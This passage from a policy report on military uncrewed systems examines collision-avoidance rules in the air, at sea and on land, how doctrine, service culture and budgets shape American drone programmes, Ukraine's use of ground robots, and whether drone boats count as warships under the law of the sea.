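| Two aircraft | 500 knots (926 km/h) | 5 nautical miles | 36 seconds |
| Two ships | 30 knots (56 km/h) | 6 nautical miles | 12 minutes |
| Ground robot and ditch | 20 km/h | 10 metres | 1.8 seconds |

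The US Federal Aviation Administration has long told pilots to allow about 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of its way. A pilot who sees the other aircraft five miles away, 36 seconds before a collision, has enough time, but may well not see it that early. From five miles, a small aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan looks about an eighth as wide as the moon. On a collision course it also stays at the same point in the windscreen, so no movement catches the pilot's eye. At the same closing speed, a pilot who first notices it 1.7 miles away has only the 12.5 seconds left. A remote pilot also has to rely on a camera and a delayed signal.

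Ships have much more time, but they turn slowly, so they need to use it early. Take two ships heading straight at each other at 15 knots each. If only one of them turns, they will miss each other by

distance apart × sin(angle of turn / 2)

If the ship acts when the other vessel is six miles away, with 12 minutes left, it needs to turn by only about 10 degrees to pass a kilometre away. If it waits until they are one mile apart, with two minutes left, it needs to turn by about 65 degrees, even if it could turn instantly. A computer can calculate the turn in far less than 12 minutes, but it is much harder to know what the other crew will do.

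The ground robot has the least time to react, but it can stop. On firm ground it might brake from 20 km/h in about three metres, which leaves its software 1.2 seconds to detect the ditch. On mud, braking could take nearly eight metres and leave 0.4 seconds. With the two- to three-second delay that CSIS found on Ukrainian drone links, a remote operator would see the ditch after the robot had driven into it.

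Stopping is a safe response to uncertainty for a robot on a training ground. But a ship that stops becomes an obstacle to other traffic, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

### Keeping drones away from airliners

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, already covered pilotless aircraft. Under Article 8, nobody may fly one over a country without that country's special permission. The article also requires each state to control pilotless flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft in regions open to them.

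The Convention applies only to civil aircraft, so military ones are largely exempt. They still need permission to cross another country's territory, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their air forces. The Convention doesn't specify what due regard requires. A fighter pilot can look out of the cockpit for other aircraft, but an air force flying a drone needs a substitute, such as ground radar, an escort aircraft or onboard sensors.

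The simplest way to avoid collisions is to fly in segregated airspace, a strictly defined area that authorities close to ordinary traffic. This is enough for testing and most training, but it is very restrictive for a surveillance aircraft that has to cross a continent.

Germany's Euro Hawk was a version of the American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance jet, with German equipment for intercepting signals. The defence ministry awarded a $559 million contract for it in 2007, and the first aircraft reached Germany in July 2011, according to AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013). The air force planned to buy four more. The Local's *Germany kills 'Euro Hawk' drone programme* (2013) reported that the ministry cancelled them in May 2013, after spending €508 million on the prototype.

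The German press blamed Euro Hawk's lack of an automatic anti-collision system and reported that the European aviation safety agency would let it fly only over unpopulated areas. But the ministry complained of gaps in the American company's technical documentation, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2013). DW reported that tests to obtain the missing data would have cost hundreds of millions of euros. OSW also mentions press reports that the prototype had trouble keeping contact with its ground station.

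The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, insisted in a statement quoted in AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013) that the aircraft could be certified. Its spokesperson said that only the prototype would have lacked automatic collision avoidance. Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV* points out that collision avoidance can't have been the whole problem if later aircraft would have had the system and certification might still have cost another €600 million.

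Euro Hawk is therefore good evidence that difficulty getting access to shared airspace can stop an uncrewed aircraft, but a poor basis for concluding that it stops autonomy. The authorities would have had the same worries if a person had steered the whole flight by remote control. An aircraft that could detect an airliner and turn away by itself would have been more autonomous and probably easier to certify.

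### The collision rules at sea

Collision rules give navies less freedom than air forces. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) apply to "all vessels upon the high seas" and connected waters. In the text reproduced in NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026), the special provisions for warships concern lights, shapes and sound signals, so warships must follow the same steering rules as other vessels. Navies also can't reserve an area of sea as easily as air forces can reserve airspace. They can warn ships about an exercise, but no state may close the high seas.

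Some of the rules could be programmed almost as written. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change", which a radar and a few lines of code can check. But the rule adds that there may be a risk even when the bearing does change, particularly near a very large ship, and that if there is any doubt, the risk must be assumed to exist. In a busy strait, software that treated every doubt as a risk would repeatedly maneuver to avoid ships that were not going to hit it.

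Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Cameras and microphones can replace human eyes and ears, but the lookout must also allow a "full appraisal of the situation". For example, a boat counts as "engaged in fishing" if its nets or other gear restrict its movement, but not if it is only trailing trolling lines. In most encounters, other vessels must keep clear of a boat engaged in fishing, so the software has to recognise a boat's activity as well as its type.

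Rule 8 requires any action to avoid a collision to be taken in "ample time" and with "good seamanship". The action must also be large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice, so that they can tell what the first vessel is doing. A program that looked for the most efficient route might choose the 10-degree turn in the example above, which would prevent the collision but could be too slight for the other crew to see. They might then make a turn of their own that puts the vessels back on a collision course.

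The rules on right of way depend even more on what other people intend. When two motor vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its right-hand side must give way. The other, called the "stand-on" vessel, must keep its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel isn't taking appropriate action, and it must act once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

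A drone boat that is the stand-on vessel may be four minutes from a collision with no sign that the other vessel is turning. The other crew may not have seen it, or they may be about to turn. If the drone boat turns left just as they turn right, the two could be on a collision course again. The rules discourage that left turn, but they don't specify how many minutes must pass before the other crew's failure to act becomes "apparent". A programmer has to choose a number, and the best one may differ between a ferry and a yacht.

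These duties also apply to only two vessels at a time. When three meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third. Rule 2 makes everyone responsible for taking the precautions required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", which no list could cover completely. It also allows a vessel to break the other rules to avoid immediate danger.

In *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea*, Touchton (2016), then chief autonomy scientist at the American company Leidos, similarly argues that an autonomous ship has to avoid collisions, follow the rules, and not make manoeuvres that would surprise or alarm nearby crews.

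Human crews often fall short of this standard. In 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* off Japan, and seven American sailors died. gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation* reported that US accident investigators told the Navy to review how it trains officers in the collision rules. Software could make mistakes and still be safer than a tired crew, but confirming that would require measuring how well each avoids collisions.

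### From Sea Hunter to the drone boats

Leidos and DARPA tried to write the rules for avoiding collisions into software for Sea Hunter, an American drone ship designed to follow submarines. Leidos first installed the software on a 32-foot (10-metre) work boat and ran about 26,000 simulations. On the water, the boat went through 101 scenarios, changing its course and speed by itself and staying a kilometre away from an interfering vessel, according to Naval Technology. Leidos left encounters with several vessels, or with a hostile one, for later.

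Sea Hunter passed three increasingly difficult tests of its compliance with the collision-avoidance rules between February and September 2017. DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) calls the scenarios "operationally realistic" but doesn't give the number of encounters or near misses. DARPA thought the design could enter naval operations by 2018.

Eight years later, the Navy was still describing Sea Hunter and a similar vessel, Seahawk, as research prototypes (Barrett, 2026, *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling*). The collision rules are only one possible reason. Another is that sailors still have to board Seahawk to refuel it at sea, a serious limitation for a ship meant to spend months without a crew.

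Smaller American drone boats have had more basic problems. In July 2025, during a naval test off California, one boat stalled and another smashed into its side and jumped over its deck. Reuters revealed the accident that August. A few weeks before the collision, another drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment.

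A Reuters source blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software companies. Neither accident involved a difficult question of seamanship. A stalled boat is about the simplest obstacle at sea, and The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching it at high speed.

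The US used the boats in the war with Iran despite the accidents. BlackSea, one of the two companies whose boats collided, makes a five-metre craft called the GARC. The Pentagon said that by late March 2026, GARCs had patrolled for more than 450 hours and over 2,200 nautical miles. That is an average of about five knots, a speed at which collisions are easier to avoid and do less damage. Another GARC had recently broken down in a failed test in the Middle East, according to a source quoted in *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran*, a Reuters report syndicated by NDTV.

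The Navy also kept buying drone ships, announcing contracts for 30 medium-sized ones in September 2026 (Ceder (2026), in *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). A month later, one of its drone vessels was on its first deployment (Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*).

Two civilian accidents are more informative about the collision rules, because each involved a crewed vessel. In August 2024 a 4.8-metre research boat belonging to NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, was holding its position on Lake Erie, returning automatically to its waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres). A 45-foot pleasure boat ran into it, and one person was slightly injured.

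Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that investigators found only about a foot of the research boat's hull showed above the water. Other boats' radar was unlikely to detect it, and it had no way to sound a warning. The investigators also found that a pilot on shore was monitoring it too passively. They concluded that the boat effectively had no proper lookout and wasn't autonomous enough to avoid traffic by itself. The United States had no industry-wide standards for such vessels, and the investigators asked the Coast Guard to write some.

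In September 2025, a boat carrying wind-farm workers hit a small survey drone off the English coast in daylight and under clear skies. The drone sank, but nobody was hurt. The UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) does not yet give a cause, but the investigation covered whether the two vessels could see and communicate with each other.

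A low hull makes a boat harder to detect, which is useful for an attack boat but a weakness in a survey boat. The features that hide a drone boat from an enemy's radar also hide it from a fishing crew. Better avoidance software on the drone boat only partly compensates, because the COLREGs expect both vessels to help avoid a collision.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that a mandatory version is expected by July 2030, to take effect in 2032.

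The text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), applies to cargo ships and exempts warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service. It gives autonomous ships no privileges over conventional ones. They have to follow the COLREGs, a person must be able to override the navigation system, and each ship needs a planned safe state for when it can no longer operate within its limits. The code calls for "timely" decisions but doesn't specify how many minutes count as "ample time", so designers still have to make that judgement and persuade a national authority that it is right.

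### Safety distances and remote stops on land

Traffic law covers public roads, but no international rule determines which of two vehicles gives way in a field. Armies instead write their own safety procedures, which in practice mostly keep people away from the robot and give someone a button to stop it.

The cars in DARPA's 2005 desert race drove themselves, but people managed the encounter between two of them. Officials could pause any car by radio, and they halted the leader so that Stanley, the Stanford car that won the race, could overtake.

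A remote stop usually needs a rule for what the robot does when the link breaks. Suppose a robot brakes whenever it has heard nothing from its operator for one second. At 20 km/h it would travel about nine metres before stopping on firm ground and 13 on mud. At 40 km/h it would travel about 24 metres on firm ground and 42 on mud. Nobody in the robot's path should stand closer than that, and a careful army would add a margin.

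On a training area, this requires little more than space. Near the front it can be dangerous, because a jammer that breaks the link would also stop the robot. If the army turns off the automatic stop, the robot can keep moving, but the soldiers waiting for it in a trench lose that protection. Having the robot slow down for the last few metres would help them, but it would keep the robot in view of the enemy for longer.

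### Does collision risk delay autonomy?

In peacetime, collision risk clearly delays some uncrewed machines. Germany gave up an aircraft largely because of difficulty getting permission to fly it, and collisions in American tests led to a paused contract. In war, fewer civilians may be nearby, and an accident that would end a peacetime programme seems minor compared with the losses from sending a crew. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil aircraft when Russia invaded in February 2022, so its drone pilots have not had to avoid airliners.

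But war doesn't clear civilian traffic from every domain. According to an IMO resolution of May 2026, the conflict around the Gulf, where American drone boats were patrolling, had stranded more than 1,500 vessels and about 20,000 seafarers. The collision rules also have no general exception for wartime, though a navy that is fighting may give them less weight.

Other obstacles evidently slowed autonomy more than collision risk did, because autonomy made only limited gains where war removed that risk. Ukraine's one-way attack drones fly long routes by themselves, but waypoint navigation was already an old technology. Its drone boats have mostly remained under remote control, and its ground robots made their first long trips without a driver only after years of war.

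The order in which the domains have advanced also doesn't fit this theory. A collision in the air could kill the most people, yet navigation autonomy has advanced much further there than on land, where the most likely victims are a few soldiers. Segregated airspace probably explains much of this, since an air force can test a drone there for years without encountering an airliner. The sea fits the theory best, because drone boats share it with civilian traffic almost as soon as they leave port.

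Collision risk therefore seems to limit where and when uncrewed machines may operate more than how autonomous they become. It can encourage one kind of autonomy, because a machine that avoids traffic by itself is easier to allow among other people's ships and aircraft. Wartime experience won't necessarily provide that ability. Ukraine's airspace is closed to airliners, so when it reopens, many of the country's drones will never have had to give way to one.

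## Doctrine, service culture and money

Mud and ditches hinder an American ground robot as much as a Ukrainian one. Yet Ukraine's ground robots complete about a thousand missions a day, while the US Army, which has far more money, cancelled its main robotic fighting vehicle in 2025. The difference must come partly from the armies themselves. One obvious reason is that Ukraine is at war. But the machines an armed force buys could also depend on its habits, its rivalries and its ideas about what kind of fighting it exists to do.

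In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald (2025) argue that such ideas explain why the American uncrewed arsenal came to consist mainly of remotely controlled aircraft. They also count mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as uncrewed systems, so the preference for aircraft over these alternatives needs explaining.

### Two beliefs about war

One influential belief was that technology occasionally transforms warfare, and that the first country to exploit the change will win. Its best-known champion was Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than 40 years. In the 1980s the office translated Soviet research on automation, according to Carl Rhodes's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army. Marshall also cultivated junior officers and civilians who later rose to senior posts. Supporters of this belief wanted better sensors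 and long-range missiles to shorten the time between finding and hitting a target.

The other belief, which grew out of the Vietnam War, was that Americans would stop supporting a war if too many of their soldiers died. It favoured machines that kept soldiers out of danger. Schneider doubts that the public is so averse to casualties. At the book's launch, according to the Hoover Institution, she said that casualties eroded support mainly when people didn't believe in a war or expected to lose it. Even if the belief is mistaken, it can shape budgets if the officials who write them hold it.

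Wars influenced which belief attracted money. The 1991 Gulf War helped the advocates of missiles. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States fought enemies with weak air defences and shifted money towards drones that could watch and strike without risking a pilot. Schneider and Macdonald think this came at the expense of missiles and mines that would be more useful against a strong opponent.

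Schneider and Macdonald also emphasize service identity, meaning each service's idea of what it is for. Pilots run the US Air Force, yet it bought the most prominent drones. They argue that the Air Force was insecure about its status as an independent service, so it took on drone missions that might otherwise have gone to a rival. It also preferred aircraft that suited its traditional idea of strategic air power.

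The authors support their case with documents and interviews with senior officials, including former defence secretary Bill Perry. This is good evidence of what officials believed, but weaker evidence that different beliefs would have produced a different arsenal. Officials may also overestimate their own influence when they look back.

Wes Hutto, who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found its account of cause and effect ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald give much of the credit to individuals who promoted particular technologies, but in Hutto's reading those people succeeded only when a war made their technology useful. Rhodes thinks the book should have said more about that usefulness. The Predator, an armed surveillance drone, was not especially advanced, but it could watch an area for longer than crewed aircraft could. The book also has little on the CIA, which did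 much of the early work on the Predator.

Service identity is also a weak explanation because it can account for almost any outcome. One can say that the Air Force bought drones to protect its territory, but if it had rejected them, one could have said that pilots were protecting their jobs.

Comparing two services that used similar aircraft is a better test of culture's influence. The Army's Gray Eagle is closely related to the Air Force's Predator and comes from the same manufacturer. The Air Force had trained pilots land its Predators by hand, watching through a camera. The Army assigned the Gray Eagle to enlisted soldiers who weren't pilots and let software handle take-off and landing. The Gray Eagle was about a decade newer, so better technology explains some of the difference. But the Air Force kept landing its larger MQ-9 by hand for years, even though automatic landing was available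 and caused fewer accidents in the study that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite. Culture probably delayed autonomous navigation in this case, even though navigation is usually easiest in the air.

### What doctrine has to settle

Doctrine is an armed force's agreed way of fighting. It covers how units move, supply themselves and work together, and officers learn it long before they need it. An army that buys a new machine without changing its doctrine will have trouble using the machine routinely.

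Suppose an infantry battalion of 700 soldiers receives 20 robots to carry supplies. If each company controls its own, a commander who needs water can send a robot immediately, but a robot in a quiet sector may sit idle while another company runs short. If the battalion controls them all, it can send them where they are most needed, but every company has to request a robot from the battalion.

The robots also need repairs. The battalion's mechanics know how to fix trucks, but a robot may fail because of its radio or software. If the manufacturer does the repairs, someone has to send the robot back or bring a technician close to the front.

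The hardest question is which units give up soldiers. With one operator per robot and five mechanics, the battalion needs 25 soldiers to run and maintain its robots. If its total strength stays at 700 and three rifle companies supply the 25, each loses about eight soldiers. The company commanders feel that loss at once, while the benefit depends on robots they may not yet trust. Better navigation software could reduce the number of operators, but it would do little to reduce the number of mechanics.

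Ukraine has answered some of these questions by giving almost every brigade its own ground-robot company or battalion. The American answers are less settled. *House lawmakers want the Navy to deploy drone boats faster* (Williams, 2026) reports that a House committee's draft defence policy bill in June 2026 would have pushed Navy leaders to develop a clear strategy for drone boats. The Navy had by then been experimenting with them for years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* more generally criticises the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons to American training and doctrine.

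### The Navy's tanker

In 2013 the X-47B, an experimental Navy jet with no cockpit, landed itself on an aircraft carrier. Landing on a short, moving deck is one of the hardest tasks in flying, so the test was a major achievement in navigation autonomy.

The Navy had planned to follow the X-47B with an operational drone for surveillance and attack. But some officials and members of Congress wanted an aircraft that could patrol near the carrier for many hours, while others wanted a stealthy bomber that could reach heavily defended targets. Early in 2016 the Navy turned the project into a refuelling aircraft instead, the MQ-25 Stingray.

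In June 2021 a Boeing test aircraft for the programme became the first drone to refuel a crewed F/A-18 fighter. The Navy requested $1.75 billion for fiscal 2027 to pay for three aircraft and further development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

Service identity fits this history well, because a drone tanker leaves the attacking to pilots and helps them fly further. But the choice also had practical advantages. The Navy was using some of its fighters to refuel others, and a drone tanker would free them for combat. A tanker was also easier to design than a stealthy bomber. A lack of navigation software was not the main obstacle, since the X-47B had landed on a carrier three years before the Navy changed its plans.

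### The Army's cancelled fighting vehicle

The Army planned light, medium and heavy versions of its Robotic Combat Vehicle. The robots would drive ahead of crewed armoured vehicles, scout, and take the enemy's first shots. In early trials, soldiers controlled them from another armoured vehicle, typically with one driving each robot and another operating its sensors and weapon.

In 2023 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes of the light version. It cancelled the programme in 2025. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll objected to the cost of a vehicle that a very cheap drone could destroy.

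That objection has little to do with culture. It also applies less to Ukraine's ground robots, which are much cheaper and mostly carry supplies. The Army had designed an expensive robot for its traditional armoured formations, but aerial drones made those formations more vulnerable while the Army was still testing prototypes. Better autonomy would have reduced the number of operators but wouldn't have stopped a drone from destroying the vehicle.

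In 2026, land robots had no large American programme of their own. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed roughly $20 million extra for developing uncrewed ground vehicles, but placed it within the budget for the XM30, a new infantry fighting vehicle. House appropriators wanted to cut the XM30's budget from $840 million to $320 million because they thought the Army had asked for the money too early. A robot project that depends on a larger vehicle's budget can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the robot.

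### The Air Force's new wingmen

The Air Force had tried uncrewed combat jets before. It developed the X-45A with DARPA, and the aircraft first flew in 2002. In 2006, the Air Force left the joint programme that followed, and for more than a decade it concentrated on the remotely piloted aircraft it needed in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The US Air Force's interest in uncrewed jets grew again as it prepared for a possible war with China, which has many more aircraft and missiles than the enemies of the previous 20 years. In 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, based on two for each of 200 planned new fighters and 300 F-35s.

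That calculation starts from the number of crewed fighters, as one would expect from a service led by pilots. At the book launch, Schneider said the Air Force would adopt uncrewed aircraft "in a way that propagates the core idea about strategic air power". A CCA adds weapons to a formation and leaves a pilot in charge of it.

But an Air Force with no attachment to pilots might have made a similar choice, because a fighter can keep a short radio link to a nearby drone when jamming blocks satellites, and a pilot can make decisions that the software can't. Budgets are a better indication of priorities. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $2.6 billion for CCAs and $21.4 billion for the F-35. The Air Force has changed its plans considerably since 2006, but crewed fighters still get most of the money.

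### Where the money goes

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own budget category in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives the split by domain, along with another $1.2 billion for software and networking that serves several domains. No equivalent split is public for 2027, so the last column is the sum of the individual programmes that the Congressional Research Service lists.

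| Domain | Fiscal 2026 request | Share of the four domains | Selected programmes, fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | $9.4 billion | 78% | $5.8 billion |
| Sea surface | $1.7 billion | 14% | $0.43 billion |
| Undersea | $734 million | 6% | $0.58 billion |
| Land | $210 million | 2% | No separate entry |

In 2026 the Pentagon requested almost 45 times as much for the air as for land. The 2027 column leaves out many smaller programmes and a very large new fund, so it doesn't show that spending fell. The missing entry for land means only that the Army had no robot programme prominent enough for the list, not that it had no money for robots.

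The 2026 figures also measure spending on uncrewed machines more than on autonomy, since the air category includes remotely operated aircraft.

The new fund would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap drones. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and for 2027 the Pentagon sought $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

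The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new secondary name, divides the $53.6 billion by purpose:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems for all four domains
- $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones and other uncrewed systems
- $13.5 billion for logistics under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", which lets machines work together
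- $4.3 billion for the people, training and organisations needed to use them

Less than a third of the money would therefore buy uncrewed systems directly, and the Pentagon didn't say how much of that was for land systems. Officials seem to recognise the doctrine problem, since the $4.3 billion would help train operators, planners and commanders.

### What Congress did with the request

In June 2026, Senate appropriators were already doubtful about another defence reconciliation bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if the bill failed, the department would have to consider giving up some advanced traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

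By September, the House and two congressional committees had each backed the $1 billion in the regular budget, leaving the rest to reconciliation. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted to restrict the group's money, along with the defence secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required.

In November, Senate appropriators proposed an extra $3 billion for the group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If this came on top of the original $1 billion, the total would be about 7 percent of what the Pentagon had sought but almost 18 times the 2026 amount. The committee spread its drone and counter-drone money across the services, which gives them more influence over what to buy. If Schneider and Macdonald are right, that influence will favour machines that fit each service's existing plans.

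The reconciliation money looked unlikely by then. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

Lawmakers also disagreed about funding for uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to raise the regular budget from $380 million to $750 million, while House appropriators wanted to cut it to $280 million. Both proposals covered the same vessels operating in the same ocean, so a difference this large must come from judgements about the programme or from politics.

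Even approved money takes time to have an effect. Senate appropriators noted that almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money. They also argued that one-time funding gives companies little reason to build new factories. A company that expects one large order and no more after it will be wary of hiring people it may soon have to dismiss.

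### Ukraine's shortage of soldiers

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers gave it a stronger reason to change how it fights. Front-line units are often at only 50 to 60 percent of their intended strength, and some are as low as 30 percent, according to *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026). Analysts put the army's total shortfall at about 300,000 people. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

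If two of those 12 go back for water and ammunition, the position loses a sixth of its defenders until they return. If drones kill them on the way, replacements may not come. A robot that gets stuck in the mud half the time could still be worth sending instead. An American battalion on exercise has enough drivers and nobody is shooting at them, so the same robot would only be an unreliable way to carry supplies.

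The shortage therefore lowers the standard a robot must meet before an army uses it. The terrain is no easier, but commanders accept more failures because the alternative is worse. This may explain why ground robots spread so widely in Ukraine before they could drive themselves.

Rhodes and Schneider both think that service culture matters more in peacetime than in war, and Ukraine's experience supports this. A Ukrainian commander who takes soldiers off other duties to operate robots may see the benefit within days, while the hypothetical American battalion above could wait years for a war to show that its 25 soldiers were well used.

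But a lack of soldiers can't be the whole explanation. Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine and has still sent thousands of ground robots to the front. Both armies have to supply their troops under constant attack from aerial drones, so the danger probably matters at least as much as the shortage. Livingstone had already described the shortage in February 2026, before most of that year's fourfold growth in robot missions. Ukraine needed factories, trained crews and units organised to use the robots to achieve that growth.

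The shortage has also increased the number of robots more than their autonomy. Ukraine is shortest of infantry, and remotely controlled robots already help with that. The average front-line soldier is in his mid-40s, and someone too old or too badly injured to carry ammunition to a trench may still be able to steer a robot from a shelter. The pressure for self-driving robots will grow much stronger if Ukraine also runs short of operators.

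### Does spending cause the gap?

The American budget follows the usual ranking of air, sea and land almost exactly. Low Pentagon spending may be holding ground robots back, but officials may also spend little on them because they don't work well enough. Both could be true. More money for a domain buys more machines, and the experience and data they produce make the next budget request easier to justify.

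Money does not seem to be the main cause of the gap in navigation autonomy. The 2026 funding request for undersea systems was less than a tenth of the request for air systems, yet uncrewed submarines, out of necessity, probably navigate without an operator better than any other group of uncrewed vehicles.

Land autonomy has also received far more money than the military figures show. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024. That is nearly 50 times the Pentagon's 2026 request for ground robots. But robotaxi companies spent their money on driving in cities, where their paying passengers are, so it has helped much less with driving through craters and mud.

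The opposite view is more convincing when it comes to the number of machines, though a lack of money is still not the obstacle. Suppose a simple supply robot costs $20,000. The $210 million requested for land would buy about 10,000 of them if the Army spent it on nothing else. The United States could therefore afford a large fleet of remotely controlled robots like Ukraine's. The main reason it doesn't have one is that the Army has had no urgent need for such robots and no agreed way of using them.

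A large increase in spending on one domain would be a good test, especially if officials made it before the technology had visibly improved. The $54.6 billion request might have provided one, but the Pentagon didn't publish a breakdown by domain, and Congress seems unlikely to fund most of it. If ground robots received several billion dollars a year for off-road navigation and still couldn't cross a shelled field alone, that would be strong evidence that terrain matters more than budget.

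## Legal status and responsibility when a machine does harm

An armed force may hesitate to use a machine it can afford if nobody is sure who would answer for the harm it does. The legal risk depends on the machine's legal status, whether its attacks can comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), and who is responsible for any harm. The answers differ between the air, the sea and land.

### When a drone boat counts as a warship

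Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries that state's marks. A commissioned officer must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition grew out of efforts to distinguish navies from privateers, which were private ships that governments licensed to plunder their enemies. The 1856 Paris Declaration abolished privateering.

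The dispute over whether a drone boat can be a warship is mostly about the crew, since a navy can easily put its flag on the boat. Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) explains the American position that the officer and crew can do their jobs remotely. The head of the US Navy decides which uncrewed vessels to designate as warships. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it accepts the convention's definition of a warship as customary law.

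*From technology to law*, a legal paper on sea drones, accepts that an officer ashore can command a boat but argues that the crew must be aboard. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, doubts that sea drones are ships, because another article of the convention requires ships to have crews. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, from the Beijing think tank SCSPI, accuses the United States of trying to make law by itself.

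Article 29 doesn't contain the words "on board", so its text doesn't settle the matter. Its purpose favours the American reading, since an officer in a control room is under the same discipline as one on a ship's bridge. Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion piece, makes a similar argument. But the American reading becomes less convincing as the boat becomes more autonomous, because software can't hold an officer's commission and a crew that has no contact with the boat for a week is barely manning it.

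The 2025 Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, accepts that a warship may be autonomous but classes the explosive boats used in the war between Russia and Ukraine as weapons. Ukraine usually calls its boats "naval drones" or weapons and doesn't seem to have registered them as ships.

According to *From technology to law*, the choice has these consequences:

| Situation | If the boat is a warship | If the boat is a weapon |
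|---|---|---|
| It passes through another state's coastal waters | It has a right of innocent passage | It has no right of passage |
| It meets a merchant ship in wartime | It may stop, search and capture the ship, though this is hard with nobody aboard | It has no such right |
| It attacks an enemy warship | It attacks in its own right | Its state may use it, like a torpedo |
| Another state attacks it in peacetime | This may be an armed attack that justifies self-defence | This may be unlawful force, but not an armed attack by itself |

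A drone boat's legal right to attack probably matters less than the debate over it suggests. In the American view, a drone boat may fight only if the navy has designated it a warship or launched it from one. Read strictly, that rule casts doubt on attacks by boats that Ukraine launches from a beach. But an army may fire a missile at a warship from the same beach, even though the missile is not a warship. If the boat is also a weapon, it should not have to be a warship either.

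### Seizing a machine with nobody aboard

In December 2016 a Chinese warship took a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea. Washington called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States", meaning that other states had no right to seize or search it. China returned it about five days later. Schmitt and Goddard, who recount the incident in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, thought it was still unclear whether such craft were ships.

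Immunity may not depend on whether a drone counts as a warship. Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* explains that the United States claims it for uncrewed submarines either as extensions of the vessel that launched them or as naval auxiliaries, a category of support ship. *From technology to law* also accepts that a drone on government service might have immunity through its connection to the state, even if it isn't a warship.

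Still, immunity gives the owner grounds for a legal complaint but little physical protection. A drone has no crew to resist, and the state that takes it doesn't have to hold any prisoners. In 2022 Iranian ships picked up American surveillance drones in the Gulf and the Red Sea, then released them after US warships arrived. In war, an enemy may capture a drone whatever its status.

The crew question is much less important in the air. The Chicago Convention classes an aircraft by its use, so a military drone is a state aircraft with or without a pilot. A 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare explicitly allows a military aircraft's crew to have only "preprogrammed" it. Military aircraft have no equivalent of innocent passage, so disputes are usually about where a drone was. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, the two governments disagreed over whether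 it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone.

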